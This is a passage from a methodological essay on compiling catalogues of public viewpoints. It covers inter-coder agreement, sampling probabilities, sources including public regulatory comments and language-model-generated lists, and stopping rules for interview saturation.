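It is also unknown how well the model merged codes. De Paoli and Mathis looked for leftover duplicates by comparing the embeddings of the 66 codes, and were reassured to find no two different codes with a similarity of 1. But a score of 1 requires virtually identical text, so the check could not have caught a paraphrase. The steady rise could therefore mean that the engineers kept raising new ideas, or that the model kept rewording old ones.

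### Testing a grouping

The simplest test is to have two people sort the same statements independently. Raw agreement is misleading here, because most pairs of statements differ on any sensible reading. Ten statements make 45 pairs. Suppose two coders each sort them into five groups of two, but have no group in common. They still agree on 35 of the 45 pairs, or 78%, because they both keep those pairs apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

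κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder calls 5 of the 45 pairs "same", so chance agreement is (5/45)² + (40/45)², or about 0.80. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or about −0.13, which means the coders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

Two human researchers in Parkington and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.84 when they applied a finished set of 65 codes to twenty transcripts. This is good evidence that other people can use the codes, but it doesn't show whether a second person starting from the transcripts would have drawn up the same ones. Testing that would require two people to write lists separately and then compare them.

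If software does the grouping, the builder should run it again with the statements in a different order, and again with a slightly different threshold or prompt. Jain and colleagues ran each of three models six times on one interview with an art therapist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a high average kappa of 0.91 between runs, but no theme appeared in all six. Of the six themes that appeared in at least half of its runs, two appeared in five runs and the other four appeared in three or four. For a catalogue, a list of the entries that appear in only some runs is more useful than an average agreement score.

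A catalogue's builder can also test a grouping method on opinions that have already been sorted. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) contains 762 opinions on 100 topics, each written in five versions, and tests whether a model can count the distinct opinions in a paragraph. A grouping method is too fine for that collection if it splits the five versions of one opinion into separate viewpoints, and too coarse if it merges different opinions. The correct count still depends on how the collection's compilers divided the opinions.

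The people whose views are being merged are the best judges of whether a merger loses something, but none of these tests involves them. The builder can write the combined entry, show it to people from both sides, and ask whether it gives their position and their main reason. The two bus passengers in the table would probably accept "improve evening buses first". The mother on the main road would probably reject "don't close more streets now", because she might welcome closures once the council has protected her road. Some people will object to any wording but their own, so an objection should count only if it concerns what they want done or why. If either side objects on those grounds, the builder should split the entry, even if the larger side is content.

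### Fixing the grain

Builders should decide how finely to distinguish viewpoints before they finish collecting them. Otherwise, a builder who is still hearing new positions in the last week can always make the list look complete by merging a few of them, and may do so without noticing. A pilot batch of interviews is usually enough to write the rule, for example "a policy plus its main reason", and to list some pairs of statements that it merges and some that it keeps apart. If a later interview shows that the rule is a bad one, the builder can change it, but then has to re-sort every statement and report the change.

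Even a well-chosen grain is only one of several reasonable choices, so a report should give results at two grains. Suppose a model's answer on car-free streets mentions children cycling to school, parking for carers and people who drive to work. It covers both entries on the two-viewpoint list (1.0), three of the five (0.60) and three of the nine (0.33). If the report uses the lists of five and nine, they should nest, with every fine entry belonging to exactly one coarse entry. A reader can then see that the score fell from 0.60 to 0.33 because the answer covered only half of each viewpoint it was credited with. It mentioned cyclists but not pedestrians, carers but not deliveries, and commuters but not people who drive their relatives.

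## Choosing sources and sampling people

After settling the inclusion rule and the grain, the builder still has to find people who hold each viewpoint. If the builder picks people at random, a short formula gives the chance of finding them.

Suppose that a share p of a city's residents hold a viewpoint. One resident picked at random lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n residents picked independently all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one holder is therefore:

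Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People sampled | Viewpoint held by 1% | Held by 5% | Held by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the builder of a catalogue needs to sample about 3 ÷ p people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one who holds a given viewpoint, where p is the share of people who hold it. If the catalogue includes viewpoints held by at least 1% of people, the builder needs a sample of about 300 to have that chance for a viewpoint at the 1% minimum.

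In an interview, p is the share of people who would voice the viewpoint, which can be much smaller than the share who hold it. For example, about 3% of Americans volunteered qualified support for the death penalty, but 40% chose it when a survey offered it. A random sample of twenty people would almost certainly include somebody with that view, but there is only a 46% chance that anyone would volunteer it. Interviewers can raise p without recruiting more people by offering a few contrasting positions after the open question.

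### Why rarity matters more than the number of viewpoints

Finding every viewpoint requires sampling more people than finding any one of them. Suppose a city has ten viewpoints, each voiced by 5% of residents independently of the others. Someone compiling a catalogue would need to sample about 103 residents for a 95% chance of hearing all ten. Twenty such viewpoints would raise the number only to 117, but if there were ten viewpoints voiced by 2.5% each, it would roughly double to 209.

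Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, found the same pattern in simulations with more realistic variation. He generated 1,100 populations, each with 5,000 sources, which could stand for people or documents. Each population contained between 1 and 101 codes, and the average code appeared in 9% to 91% of sources, depending on the population. He then sampled each population 500 times under each of three scenarios and recorded how many sources it took to observe every code at least once in 95% of the runs. The number of sources needed depended more on the mean probability of observing a code than on how many codes there were.

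| Scenario | How the program chose the next source | Sources needed with 101 codes and a mean probability below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random chance | At random | Over 1,000 |
| Minimal information | At random, but keeping only sources that add at least one new code | About 46 |
| Maximal information | The source that adds the most new codes | About 20 |

Builders should plan around the rarest viewpoint they want to catch, because the rarest codes determine how long the search takes and the average probability can be misleading. If each of the 101 codes had appeared in 9% of sources, about 80 random draws would have been enough. The simulation needed over 1,000 because some codes were far rarer than average. A code could appear in as few as two of the 5,000 sources, and finding one that rare with 95% certainty takes about 3,900 draws.

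The figure of 46 also excludes most of the sources the program examines. Under minimal information, the program discards any source that adds nothing and doesn't count it, so it has to look through as many sources as random sampling does. This saves effort only if a researcher can tell quickly, perhaps from a short phone call, whether an interview will produce something new. Maximal information assumes that the researcher already knows nearly all the codes and who holds them, in which case the catalogue is almost finished.

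Efficient sampling also leaves less evidence for each code. In the maximal scenario, each code appeared only one to three times on average, which gives little protection against a misunderstanding or a false answer. Van Rijnsoever calculates that, under random sampling, observing every code at least twice takes only about 10% more sources than observing it once.

### Random or purposive sampling

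Random sampling lets a builder draw conclusions about people nobody interviewed. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen residents hold a viewpoint, then about 5% of the city probably does, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The same sample can support an estimate of how much the catalogue is still missing. But the people who reply may not be a random sample of those invited. If 5% of residents hold a view and they are half as likely as others to reply, they make up only 2.6% of respondents. The chance that 60 respondents include at least one of them is then 79%, compared with 95% if everyone were equally likely to reply.

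In purposive sampling, the researcher chooses people for the views they are likely to add. Suppose 2% of a city's residents use a wheelchair, and 30% of those want a drop-off bay on every closed street, a view that nobody else holds. Then 0.6% of residents hold this view, so a random sample of sixty residents has a 30% chance of including at least one of them. A random sample of twelve wheelchair users has a 99% chance.

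But purposive samples don't show how common a view is. If a third of a builder's interviewees use wheelchairs, the share of interviewees who want drop-off bays can't be used to estimate the share of the city's residents who do. The 99% figure also depends on picking the twelve at random from all wheelchair users. If they all come from one charity's mailing list, they may have heard the same arguments and reached the same conclusions.

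Van Rijnsoever recommends that qualitative researchers usually aim for the minimal information scenario and treat the figures for random sampling as a worst case. For a catalogue, I am less willing to give up random sampling, because prevalence floors and prevalence-weighted scores both need it. A builder can use both methods if they record which sample each person came from and estimate prevalence only from the random sample.

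### Whom each source leaves out

The sampling frame is the set of people or documents from which viewpoints could have come. Even a very large sample cannot make up for a gap in the frame, and every common source has a gap.

| Source | What it adds | Whom or what it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, and the chance to ask a follow-up | People who are hard to reach, or who won't tell a stranger what they think |
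| Open survey answers | Many people, chosen at random if the budget allows | Reasons that people hold but don't think to write down |
| Debate sites | Short, clearly separated claims | Positions that are neither plainly for nor plainly against |
| Forums | Everyday language that no researcher prompted | People who don't post, and views that other users vote down |
| Public comments on regulations | Detailed objections, and the positions of organisations | People who never hear of the proposal or have no time to write |
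| Lists written by language models | Many candidates within minutes | Rare arguments, and those based on values or experience |

*PERSPECTRA* combines a debate site with a forum. It takes all of its opinions from the debate site, Kialo, where users arrange arguments for and against a claim. The opinions average 14 words and each topic has between 4 and 18 of them, so they are easy to count. But every opinion has to go on one side or the other, and a resident who would accept street closures only after the council protects the main roads doesn't fit neatly on either.

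The compilers found Kialo's claims too terse to resemble ordinary discussion, so they searched the forum Reddit for comments on the same topics and had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in the style of those comments. In a check of 100 examples, the best-matching comments averaged only 3.3 out of 5 for relevance to the topic. Anyone who searches a forum to build a catalogue will probably have to read a lot of irrelevant material.

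Reddit supplied only wording, so an opinion common there but absent from Kialo could not enter the collection. The compilers also took at most 100 comments from each thread, in order of upvotes minus downvotes. That does little harm when the aim is to borrow phrasing, but a catalogue builder should take comments at random, because selecting by votes would discard the views that a forum's users most dislike.

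### Public comments on regulations

American federal agencies generally have to publish proposed regulations and invite anyone to comment before finalising them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Of the 8.3 million sorted by type of author, individuals wrote about 7.7 million, industry 164,000 and labour unions about 5,500. Someone building a catalogue from a thousand of these sorted comments, chosen at random, would have roughly an even chance of seeing none from a union.

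A catalogue that leaves out a group can also miss a kind of reason. Safety was the main concern in 39% of union comments but 2% of industry comments, 63% of which were mainly about economic costs and benefits. It therefore makes sense to sample comments from each type of author separately.

The number of comments is a poor guide to how common a view is, because organisations run letter-writing campaigns. One campaign about national monuments produced about 98,000 nearly identical comments. Spangher and colleagues used software to group near-duplicates, which reduced 10.8 million comments to 7.9 million distinct ones. For a list of viewpoints, a form letter counts once however many people send it. The software can miss copies that senders have paraphrased.

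### Lists written by language models

Spangher and colleagues used their collection to build DOCKETBench, which tests whether a model can read the provisions of a proposed regulation and list the claims that the public will make in comments. The test covers 558 rulemakings, with 43,371 distinct claims by real commenters.

To match the two lists, software converts every claim to an embedding and, for each model claim, finds up to three of the closest human claims from the same rulemaking. GPT-4o-mini then labels each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing", and only "same" counts as a match. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 87% of them.

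With a plain prompt, only 18% to 30% of a model's claims matched a human claim (validity), and its list included 27% to 40% of the human claims (coverage). Both measures treat the human comments as the catalogue, and coverage is the more important one for completeness. When GPT-5 wrote separate lists in the roles of seven types of commenter, its coverage rose from 38% to 60%, but it also wrote about three times as many claims.

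These figures probably understate coverage for the busiest rulemakings because of how claims are matched. If a model writes 47 claims, the judge considers at most 141 human claims, and the rest count as missed without any comparison. One rulemaking had 12,857 human claims. A model's claim that matches no human claim may still be a view someone holds, since most people never comment.

The kinds of argument that models leave out are more useful to someone building a catalogue than the totals. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of human claims. Arguments from values made up under 5% of the model's claims and 27% of human claims, while arguments from experience made up under 1% of the model's and 6% of the human ones. The model opposed a provision outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people.

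When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, most of the models also agreed least often with labour unions. GPT-5-mini took the same side as unions in 48% of these cases and the same side as government bodies in 65%. Once Spangher and colleagues allowed for differences between rulemakings and agencies, union claims appeared among the matches about as often as expected, so the lower agreement doesn't mean that the models overlooked unions more than other groups. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with unions. Asking a model to write as a union made it hardly any better at matching what unions had actually said, so a builder who wants a union's view has to ask a union.

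Newer models do better on broader arguments but are still weak on rare ones. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) used 195 *New York Times* debates, each with about five essays by invited writers. They asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write the same number of essays and make them as different from one another as possible. A typical model produced about half of the writers' distinct main arguments, and all five together produced 74%. The combined set included 98% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 68% of those that a single writer had made, which are the ones a catalogue builder needs the most help with.

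Some prompts widen a model's list of viewpoints more than others. In *More Is Not More*, giving a model an occupation, such as primary school teacher, in one sentence increased the spread of its opinions far more than telling it to consider diverse perspectives. Adding age, race and other details brought no consistent benefit. Single answers, repeated follow-up questions and simulated group discussions produced largely different opinions, so it helps to combine the three methods. But a wide spread of opinions isn't evidence that anyone holds them.

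Models can also omit viewpoints that people have already supplied. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions from Americans. Every model represented people who thought their opinion was unusual less well than it represented everyone else. If a builder uses a model to process interviews, extracting viewpoints from one transcript at a time is safer than asking for a summary of all the transcripts. Simulated respondents cannot replace the interviews, since *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that they exaggerate the most common opinion within a group and often erase minority views.

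### Gathering statements before selecting them

In Q methodology, the ranking method that Dryzek and Niemeyer favour, researchers first assemble a concourse, the whole range of statements that people make about a topic. According to *How to design a Q-sample*, the statements can come from newspapers, social media, interviews, focus groups and earlier research. The researchers then choose a smaller, representative set for participants to rank. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, groups people with similar rankings, and each group's typical ranking describes a shared viewpoint.

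*Consciring subjects* describes a study of beliefs about epilepsy in which researchers took opinions from interviews and then added perspectives from the literature. They collected 137 statements with scientific, supernatural and social themes, and reduced them to 36. According to the article, a concourse can never be complete, so the aim is to include at least the most common ideas and a diverse range of others.

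The choice of sources restricts a concourse just as it restricts a catalogue. *Factor influencing women with learning disabilities*, a study of cancer screening, took 128 statements from a systematic review, reports and websites, and reduced them to 28. The list could include a woman's opinion only if somebody had already written it down. *A Q Methodological Study on Algorithmic Intimacy, Social Connection, Well-Being* began with 46 statements based on published research, but then interviewed ten students who had used conversational AI.

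Selecting statements can also lose viewpoints. In *Resource, Collaborator, or Individual Cow?*, a study of Austrian dairy farmers, researchers collected statements from publications and online videos until few new ideas emerged. They sorted the 344 statements into 40 categories, then chose a set from them. The farmers could rank only the chosen statements. A catalogue builder can still follow the same order, gathering statements without judging them and then grouping them.

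### A mixed design

For the question about car-free streets, a builder could combine five sources in this order:

| Source | Amount | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey of adult residents, with an open question | 300 replies | It gives a 95% chance of hearing any viewpoint that 1% would volunteer, and it is the only source here that can measure prevalence |
| Interviews with groups that the survey reaches thinly, such as wheelchair users, delivery drivers and night-shift workers | 12 people per group | Twelve people picked at random from a group have a 93% chance of including a view that 20% of the group would voice |
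| Written comments to the council | All distinct comments from organisations, and a random sample from individuals | They contain detailed objections and the positions of organisations, which a survey of residents misses |
| Local forums and debate sites | A random sample of posts, including unpopular ones | They may contain views that people wouldn't express to an interviewer |
| Lists from several language models, written in different occupational roles | Until the lists mostly repeat one another | They are a cheap check for arguments that the other sources missed |

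The amounts are starting points, and a stopping rule should determine when each search ends. Commuters from outside the city need separate interviews if the catalogue is meant to include their views, because a survey of residents cannot reach them.

The builder consults the models last so that their wording doesn't shape the interview questions or the way the builder groups people's answers. The models' suggestions are only candidates for the catalogue. If a model's output includes charging drivers for entry and no resident has mentioned it, the builder can ask about it in a short follow-up survey of a new random sample. Under a 1% floor, the proposal enters the catalogue if at least 1% of residents support it, and the record should show that residents were responding to a suggestion.

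## When to stop collecting

A team that stops when it feels it has heard everything can stop too soon. Francis, Johnston and colleagues (2010) re-examined 14 interviews with British family doctors about managing sore throats without antibiotics in *What is an adequate sample size?* The researchers had judged the interviews saturated, but the thirteenth doctor had raised two new beliefs. A stopping rule fixed before collection begins replaces that judgement with a procedure others can check.

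### Three interviews with nothing new

The rule that Francis and colleagues proposed has two steps:

1. Interview at least ten people, chosen to vary in whatever ways matter for the topic, and analyse what they said.
2. Continue one interview at a time, and stop when three in a row have added nothing new.

Researchers often call this the "10 + 3" rule. Francis and colleagues also recommend having two people code the interviews independently and publishing a running count of new ideas. They admit the numbers are somewhat arbitrary and say a more varied population probably needs a larger initial sample.

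They then used the rule to decide when to end a second study, about whether relatives of people with Paget's disease, a bone disorder, would take a genetic test. The first ten relatives gave 31 beliefs. The next two added three, the thirteenth added none and the fourteenth added one. Interviews 15 to 17 added nothing, so the team stopped with 35 beliefs. If the study had covered only what would make the test easier or harder to take, the rule would have ended it after 13 interviews and missed the belief the fourteenth relative added. Francis and colleagues consider missing one belief out of 35 a tolerable error.

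Those 35 are only the beliefs that at least two people mentioned, because the researchers wanted common beliefs for a questionnaire. The relatives expressed 44 beliefs altogether, so the count left out nine. A catalogue builder who copied this practice would discard rare viewpoints before applying the rule. Discarding them also makes the rule easier to satisfy. A belief that first comes up in the latest interview has only one known holder, so it can't count as shared, and that interview automatically passes as one of the three.

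### Base size, run length and threshold

Guest, Namey and Chen measure how much new information is still arriving, instead of requiring that there be none. A researcher makes three choices. The base size is the number of interviews at the start whose codes serve as the yardstick. The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which to look for new codes. The new-information threshold is the largest acceptable value of this ratio:

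New information = new codes in the latest run ÷ all codes in the base

Their invented example has a base of four interviews, a run of two and a threshold of 5%.

| Interview | New codes | New codes in the latest run | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | | |
| 2 | 8 | | |
| 3 | 5 | | |
| 4 | 7 | (base complete: 37 codes) | |
| 5 | 4 | | |
| 6 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 ÷ 37 = 19% |
| 7 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 ÷ 37 = 11% |
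| 8 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 ÷ 37 = 3% |

The researcher stops after the eighth interview and reports saturation at "6+2", meaning six interviews and two more to confirm. With a threshold of zero, the researcher would have needed twelve interviews on the same data. The example continues to a twentieth interview, and the last eight add four more codes.

For a short list, the 5% threshold differs little from a threshold of zero. With 37 codes in the base, it permits one new code per run. With fewer than 20, a single new code exceeds 5%, so the threshold permits none. Many questions in a catalogue will have fewer than 20 viewpoints.

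Guest, Namey and Chen say that their ratio neutralises differences in how finely researchers code, because finer coding raises both the numerator and the denominator. The ten remarks about car-free streets, sorted three ways in the earlier table, are a counterexample. With a base of four and a run of two, someone who sorts them into two viewpoints stops after the sixth remark, and someone who sorts them into five stops after the eighth. Someone who sorts them into nine still finds 50% new information after the tenth, because the later remarks mostly add finer versions of positions already on the coarser lists.

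Researchers sometimes test for saturation with broader codes rather than the finest ones. *It just kind of shows that I went somewhere* (2026), a study of how people share fitness data, tracked new codes among its 58 mid-level codes because new codes could keep appearing among the 130 finer ones without changing the broader picture. The last five interviews produced one new mid-level code, and the researchers declared saturation. That is reasonable for a study of broad patterns, but someone building a catalogue has to count new viewpoints at the level of detail the finished list will use.

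Guest, Namey and Chen tested their method on three sets of real interviews. They drew 10,000 random resamples from each set, applied the rule, and measured the share of the set's codes found by the stopping point. The table gives median results for a base of four. The interview counts exclude the two or three needed for confirmation.

| Interviews | Codes in the full set | At most 5% new, run of two | Nothing new, run of three |
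|---|---|---|---|
| 40 African American men, on seeking health care | 93 | 6 interviews, 78% of codes | 14 interviews, 90% of codes |
| 48 mothers, on medical risk in pregnancy | 85 | 6 interviews, 79% of codes | 14 interviews, 89% of codes |
| 60 women in Kenya and South Africa, on HIV risk | 55 | 9 interviews, 64% of codes | 16 interviews, 76% of codes |

In the third sample, which was the most varied, the looser rule typically missed more than a third of the codes, and in the worst 5% of resamples it missed at least 55%. Even the strict rule typically missed about a quarter.

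These results may slightly understate the number of interviews needed. The researchers resampled with replacement, so the same transcript could be drawn twice, and the second draw never adds a code. A run of repeats can therefore end the search earlier than a run of new people would.

### Where the figure of twelve comes from

Many researchers justify their sample size by citing *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), for which Guest, Bunce and Johnson interviewed 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and then 30 in Nigeria. Most of the women were sex workers. They were asked how women talk about sex and how researchers could get more accurate answers about it. Two analysts worked through the transcripts in batches of six and counted the new codes each batch required.

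| Interviews | New codes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 | 20 | 100 |
| 13–18 | 5 | 105 |
| 19–24 | 2 | 107 |
| 25–30 | 2 | 109 |
| 31–36 (Nigeria) | 2 | 111 |
| 37–42 | 0 | 111 |
| 43–48 | 1 | 112 |
| 49–54 | 1 | 113 |
| 55–60 | 1 | 114 |

Guest, Bunce and Johnson analysed 60 interviews and found that the first twelve produced 100 codes, while the other 48 added only 14. They concluded that twelve interviews should be enough to understand the common perceptions of a fairly homogeneous group. They warned against using the figure to justify "quick and dirty" research, and said twelve would probably be too few for a varied group or a vague topic.

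Later studies found similar numbers for similar tasks. Hagaman and Wutich (2017), in *How many interviews are enough to identify metathemes*, used interviews with 132 people about water problems at four sites in different countries. Sixteen or fewer interviews were enough to find the three most common themes at each site, but themes that cut across all four sites took 20 to 40. The full analysis identified 240 site-specific themes.

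Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that tested saturation, 17 with real data and six with statistical models. Apart from a few outliers, the studies reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews (12 or 13 on average) or 4 to 8 focus groups.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Some looked for about 90% of codes, some for broad categories, and Hagaman and Wutich for the most common themes. The review also records the study of family doctors as reaching saturation at 14 interviews, although Francis and colleagues report that it did not meet their rule.

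In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024), Squire, Giombi and colleagues re-examined five sets of online interviews with patients or doctors, all funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. They distinguished "near saturation", when 90% of the codes eventually used had appeared, from "true saturation", when all of them had.

| Study | Total interviews | Near saturation | True saturation |
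|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| B | 48 | 21 | 47 |
| C | 70 | 23 | 67 |
| D | 35 | 15 | 33 |
| E | 35 | 15 | 32 |

In each study, the last new code appeared in one of the final four interviews, whether there were 30 interviews or 70. Squire and colleagues acknowledge that more interviews would probably have produced more codes, but they suggest that near saturation may be enough, since later interviews add little for the resources they require.

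That advice suits a study of common experiences better than a catalogue. Depending on the study, 44% to 64% of the codes that emerged after near saturation each appeared in only one interview. In four of the five studies, most belonged to core topics, such as which sources of information people trust. A score that weights every viewpoint equally would count each of these codes as much as the most popular entry.

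### Why twelve is a poor guide to contested questions

The people in these studies usually had a lot in common. Hennink and Kaiser classed 18 of the 22 sets of interviews and focus groups they compared as homogeneous, and 14 of the 16 articles those sets came from were about health. People with the same illness or the same job tend to say similar things about it. Someone cataloguing views on a contested question has to look for people who disagree. Residents, shopkeepers and delivery drivers, for example, experience a street closure differently.

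Even the 2006 study shows what a different group can add. Two of the five codes that the Nigerian interviews required were for women recruited on a university campus, who typically didn't call themselves sex workers or their partners clients. Guest, Bunce and Johnson treat these codes as variations on existing ones, which is fair for their purpose. But interviewing more women at the Accra sites (a red-light area, a hotel and a hostel) probably wouldn't have revealed these codes.

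The aims were also narrow, and interviewers often asked everyone the same questions. Squire and colleagues found that the studies with more structured interview guides reached saturation sooner. Broader interviews can reach saturation on one question long before another. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), answers to two of the four research questions stopped producing new codes early. Answers to the other two were still producing new codes at the 24th and 26th interviews, which the researchers attribute partly to the participants' varied backgrounds. A catalogue that covers sixty questions therefore needs a stopping decision for each.

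A completeness percentage also depends on which codes it is measured against. In the 2006 study, the first twelve interviews produced 100 codes, which were 92% of those found in Ghana but 88% of the 114 found across both countries. The percentage fell because the researchers did more interviews and found more codes. Nobody knows what it would be against all the codes that women in the two countries could have supplied. These denominators are easy to confuse, and Guest, Namey and Chen's 2020 paper mistakenly gives the 92% as a share of all 114 codes.

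Twelve interviews are still a good way to find common views. By the twelfth interview, 97% of the codes that Guest, Bunce and Johnson classed as high-frequency had appeared, compared with 82% of the low-frequency ones. Twelve could therefore be enough for a catalogue that admits only very common viewpoints. It is far too few for a catalogue with a 5% floor, because if 5% of people would voice a viewpoint, a random sample of twelve will more likely than not include none of them.

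The figure is cited more widely than the warnings its authors attached to it. The fitness study cited it to support its claim of saturation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a guide for researchers, offers it as a practical reference point, though only for fairly homogeneous groups. Researchers haven't settled on an alternative. *How Many Interviews Do I Need?* (2026) reports limited consensus even about which factors should determine the number.

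### What a run without anything new proves

Someone building a catalogue can calculate how much evidence of completeness a run of interviews with no new viewpoints provides, without borrowing a number from another study. Let u be the unseen share, the probability that the next person sampled holds a viewpoint not yet in the catalogue. A randomly chosen person adds nothing new with probability 1 − u, so n people chosen independently all add nothing new with probability (1 − u)ⁿ.

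Suppose that n people have just brought nothing new. If u were large, that would have been an unlikely piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of u that would have made the result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

95% upper bound on the unseen share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People in a row with nothing new | Upper bound on the unseen share |
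|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 99 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For runs of more than about ten, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n.

A catalogue can therefore lack a viewpoint held by most of the population even after three interviews add nothing new. If u were 60%, three random people would still all repeat known viewpoints about 6% of the time. *Dialoguing with algorithms*, a study of older adults with several illnesses who used generative AI in health decisions, set a rule of three before recruiting anyone. The researchers stopped at 16 people after the last three added no new subthemes. They said that saturation isn't an absolute endpoint, but they took the repetition to mean that they had enough breadth and depth to answer their questions. The last three interviews alone give very little support for that.

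An unseen share of 63% is hard to believe if thirteen people have mostly repeated one another. That bound is a worst case that uses only the last three interviews and ignores how often each viewpoint came up before them. Estimates based on singletons, the viewpoints found in only one person, use that information, and a later section works through them. But even counting the earlier interviews, the rule can still miss moderately rare views. If 10% of the population would voice a viewpoint, a random sample of thirteen people has a 25% chance of including nobody who would.

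The bound depends on several assumptions:

- **Random people.** The n people are a random sample of the population that the catalogue is about, and their answers are independent. Three members of one residents' association don't qualify.
- **A fixed list.** The builder has settled the entries and the grain before the run starts.
- **A fixed length.** The builder has chosen n in advance, and hasn't searched the interviews afterwards for a stretch without anything new.
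- **Viewpoints that come out.** People voice the views they hold and the coder recognises a new one. If they don't, the bound applies only to views that people would voice in that kind of interview and that the coder would notice.

The 10 + 3 rule violates the third assumption because the researcher checks after every interview and stops at the first run of three that add no new viewpoint. Suppose so many rare viewpoints remain that finding one barely reduces the unseen share, which stays at about 20%. The researcher will stop after an average of only five interviews beyond the initial ten. Even if the unseen share stayed at 50%, the researcher would stop after an average of 14 more.

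Hennink and Kaiser object to statistical formulas for saturation in general. They point out that qualitative researchers rarely sample at random and rarely know in advance how common a theme is, so a formula can give a misleading appearance of scientific authority. The bound avoids the second problem because it requires no guess about how common any viewpoint is. It still requires random sampling, so a purposive sample gives no bound.

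The bound also limits only the share of people whose viewpoints are missing. Many viewpoints can still be missing, as in the earlier example, where 3% of residents held six missing viewpoints between them.

### False saturation

Flanders and colleagues found that the 10 + 3 rule can signal saturation while new ideas are still arriving. They were studying the attitudes expressed in 2,530 Malaysian news articles that mentioned refugees. They compared 18 articles chosen at random with 34 shorter ones that software had chosen for variety, based on codes from a language model. Three people coded both sets without knowing which set each article came from. The articles chosen for variety produced about twice as many distinct codes per thousand characters as the random ones.

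The total number of codes never levelled off in either set, and Flanders and colleagues doubt it would have with two or three times as much text. They then tried the common remedy of counting only frequent codes, here those that appeared at least three times. Both sets now satisfied the 10 + 3 rule, but at that point the random articles had reached only 9 frequent codes, compared with 22 for the selected ones.

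That gap somewhat overstates the failure. Flanders and colleagues identified the frequent codes separately for each set, and a code has more chances to appear three times in 34 articles than in 18. Still, a researcher who had seen only the random articles would have had no sign that similar material could yield so much more.

Part of the apparent saturation came from the counting method. In retrospective counting, the researcher finishes coding, identifies the frequent codes, and then goes back to see where each one first appeared. In iterative counting, the researcher counts a code only when it reaches the required number of appearances. The invented example below has eight interviews, and two people must voice a viewpoint before it counts.

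| Interview | Viewpoint voiced | New to the list? | Retrospective count | Iterative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | C | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | A | No | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | D | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | B | No | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | C | No | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | E | Yes | 3 | 3 |

The retrospective count reaches 3 at the third interview and stays there for the next five, even though the fifth and eighth people raised new viewpoints, D and E. The count excludes them because nobody has repeated them yet, so the flat stretch looks like saturation while new viewpoints are still appearing. If a ninth person voices E, the count for the eighth interview rises from 3 to 4, which shortens the flat stretch.

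A retrospective count flattens towards the end whatever the material contains. If a code must appear in three different articles to count as frequent, no frequent code can first appear in the last two. Flanders and colleagues therefore suspect that many researchers who report quick saturation of common codes have underestimated how many documents are needed. They add that these researchers often don't say which method they used.

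A researcher who is still collecting has to count iteratively, because nobody knows yet which codes will become frequent. When Flanders and colleagues recounted this way, the curves no longer levelled off. The random articles satisfied the 10 + 3 rule once and the selected articles satisfied it several times, but many new codes appeared after each apparent plateau. This is stronger evidence against the rule than the comparison of 9 with 22, because the missing codes were in the same set that had seemed exhausted.

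In iterative counting, by contrast, the count can keep rising after the researcher has met every idea, because a code may be on the list long before its third appearance. For a catalogue, it is simpler to record every viewpoint when it first appears and apply any minimum level of support afterwards.

The number of broad themes did level off in this material, and the selected articles touched on almost all of them within 30,000 characters. The coders used very fine-grained codes, and Flanders and colleagues accept that coarser ones might have levelled off too. The result is more a reason for caution about the stopping rule than evidence that every list will keep growing.

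### A stopping rule for a catalogue

Three interviews with nothing new are a good reason to look elsewhere. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (2026) describes one project whose researchers changed their interview questions when codes repeated, instead of treating the repetition as a reason to stop recruiting. A catalogue builder can similarly switch to a different group of people. If three night-shift workers in a row repeat known positions on car-free streets, the next interview could be with a delivery driver.

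To know when to end the whole search, the builder needs a random sample and must decide in advance how many replies to check. Suppose they have 300 survey replies from randomly chosen residents. They can shuffle the replies and build the list from the first 200 and everything collected elsewhere. They then fix the entries and how finely the list separates viewpoints, and read all of the last 100 replies, even if a new viewpoint turns up early. If none contains a new viewpoint, they can be 95% confident that at most 3% of residents would give a viewpoint missing from the list.

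If one of the hundred replies contains a new viewpoint, the builder doesn't have to start again, but the upper bound on the unseen share for the fixed list rises to 4.7%. With three such replies, it rises to 7.6%. Adding the new viewpoints to the catalogue can only reduce the unseen share, so the bound still holds for the longer list. Before reading any of the hundred replies, the builder should write down the highest bound acceptable for the catalogue's purpose, and then compare the result with it.

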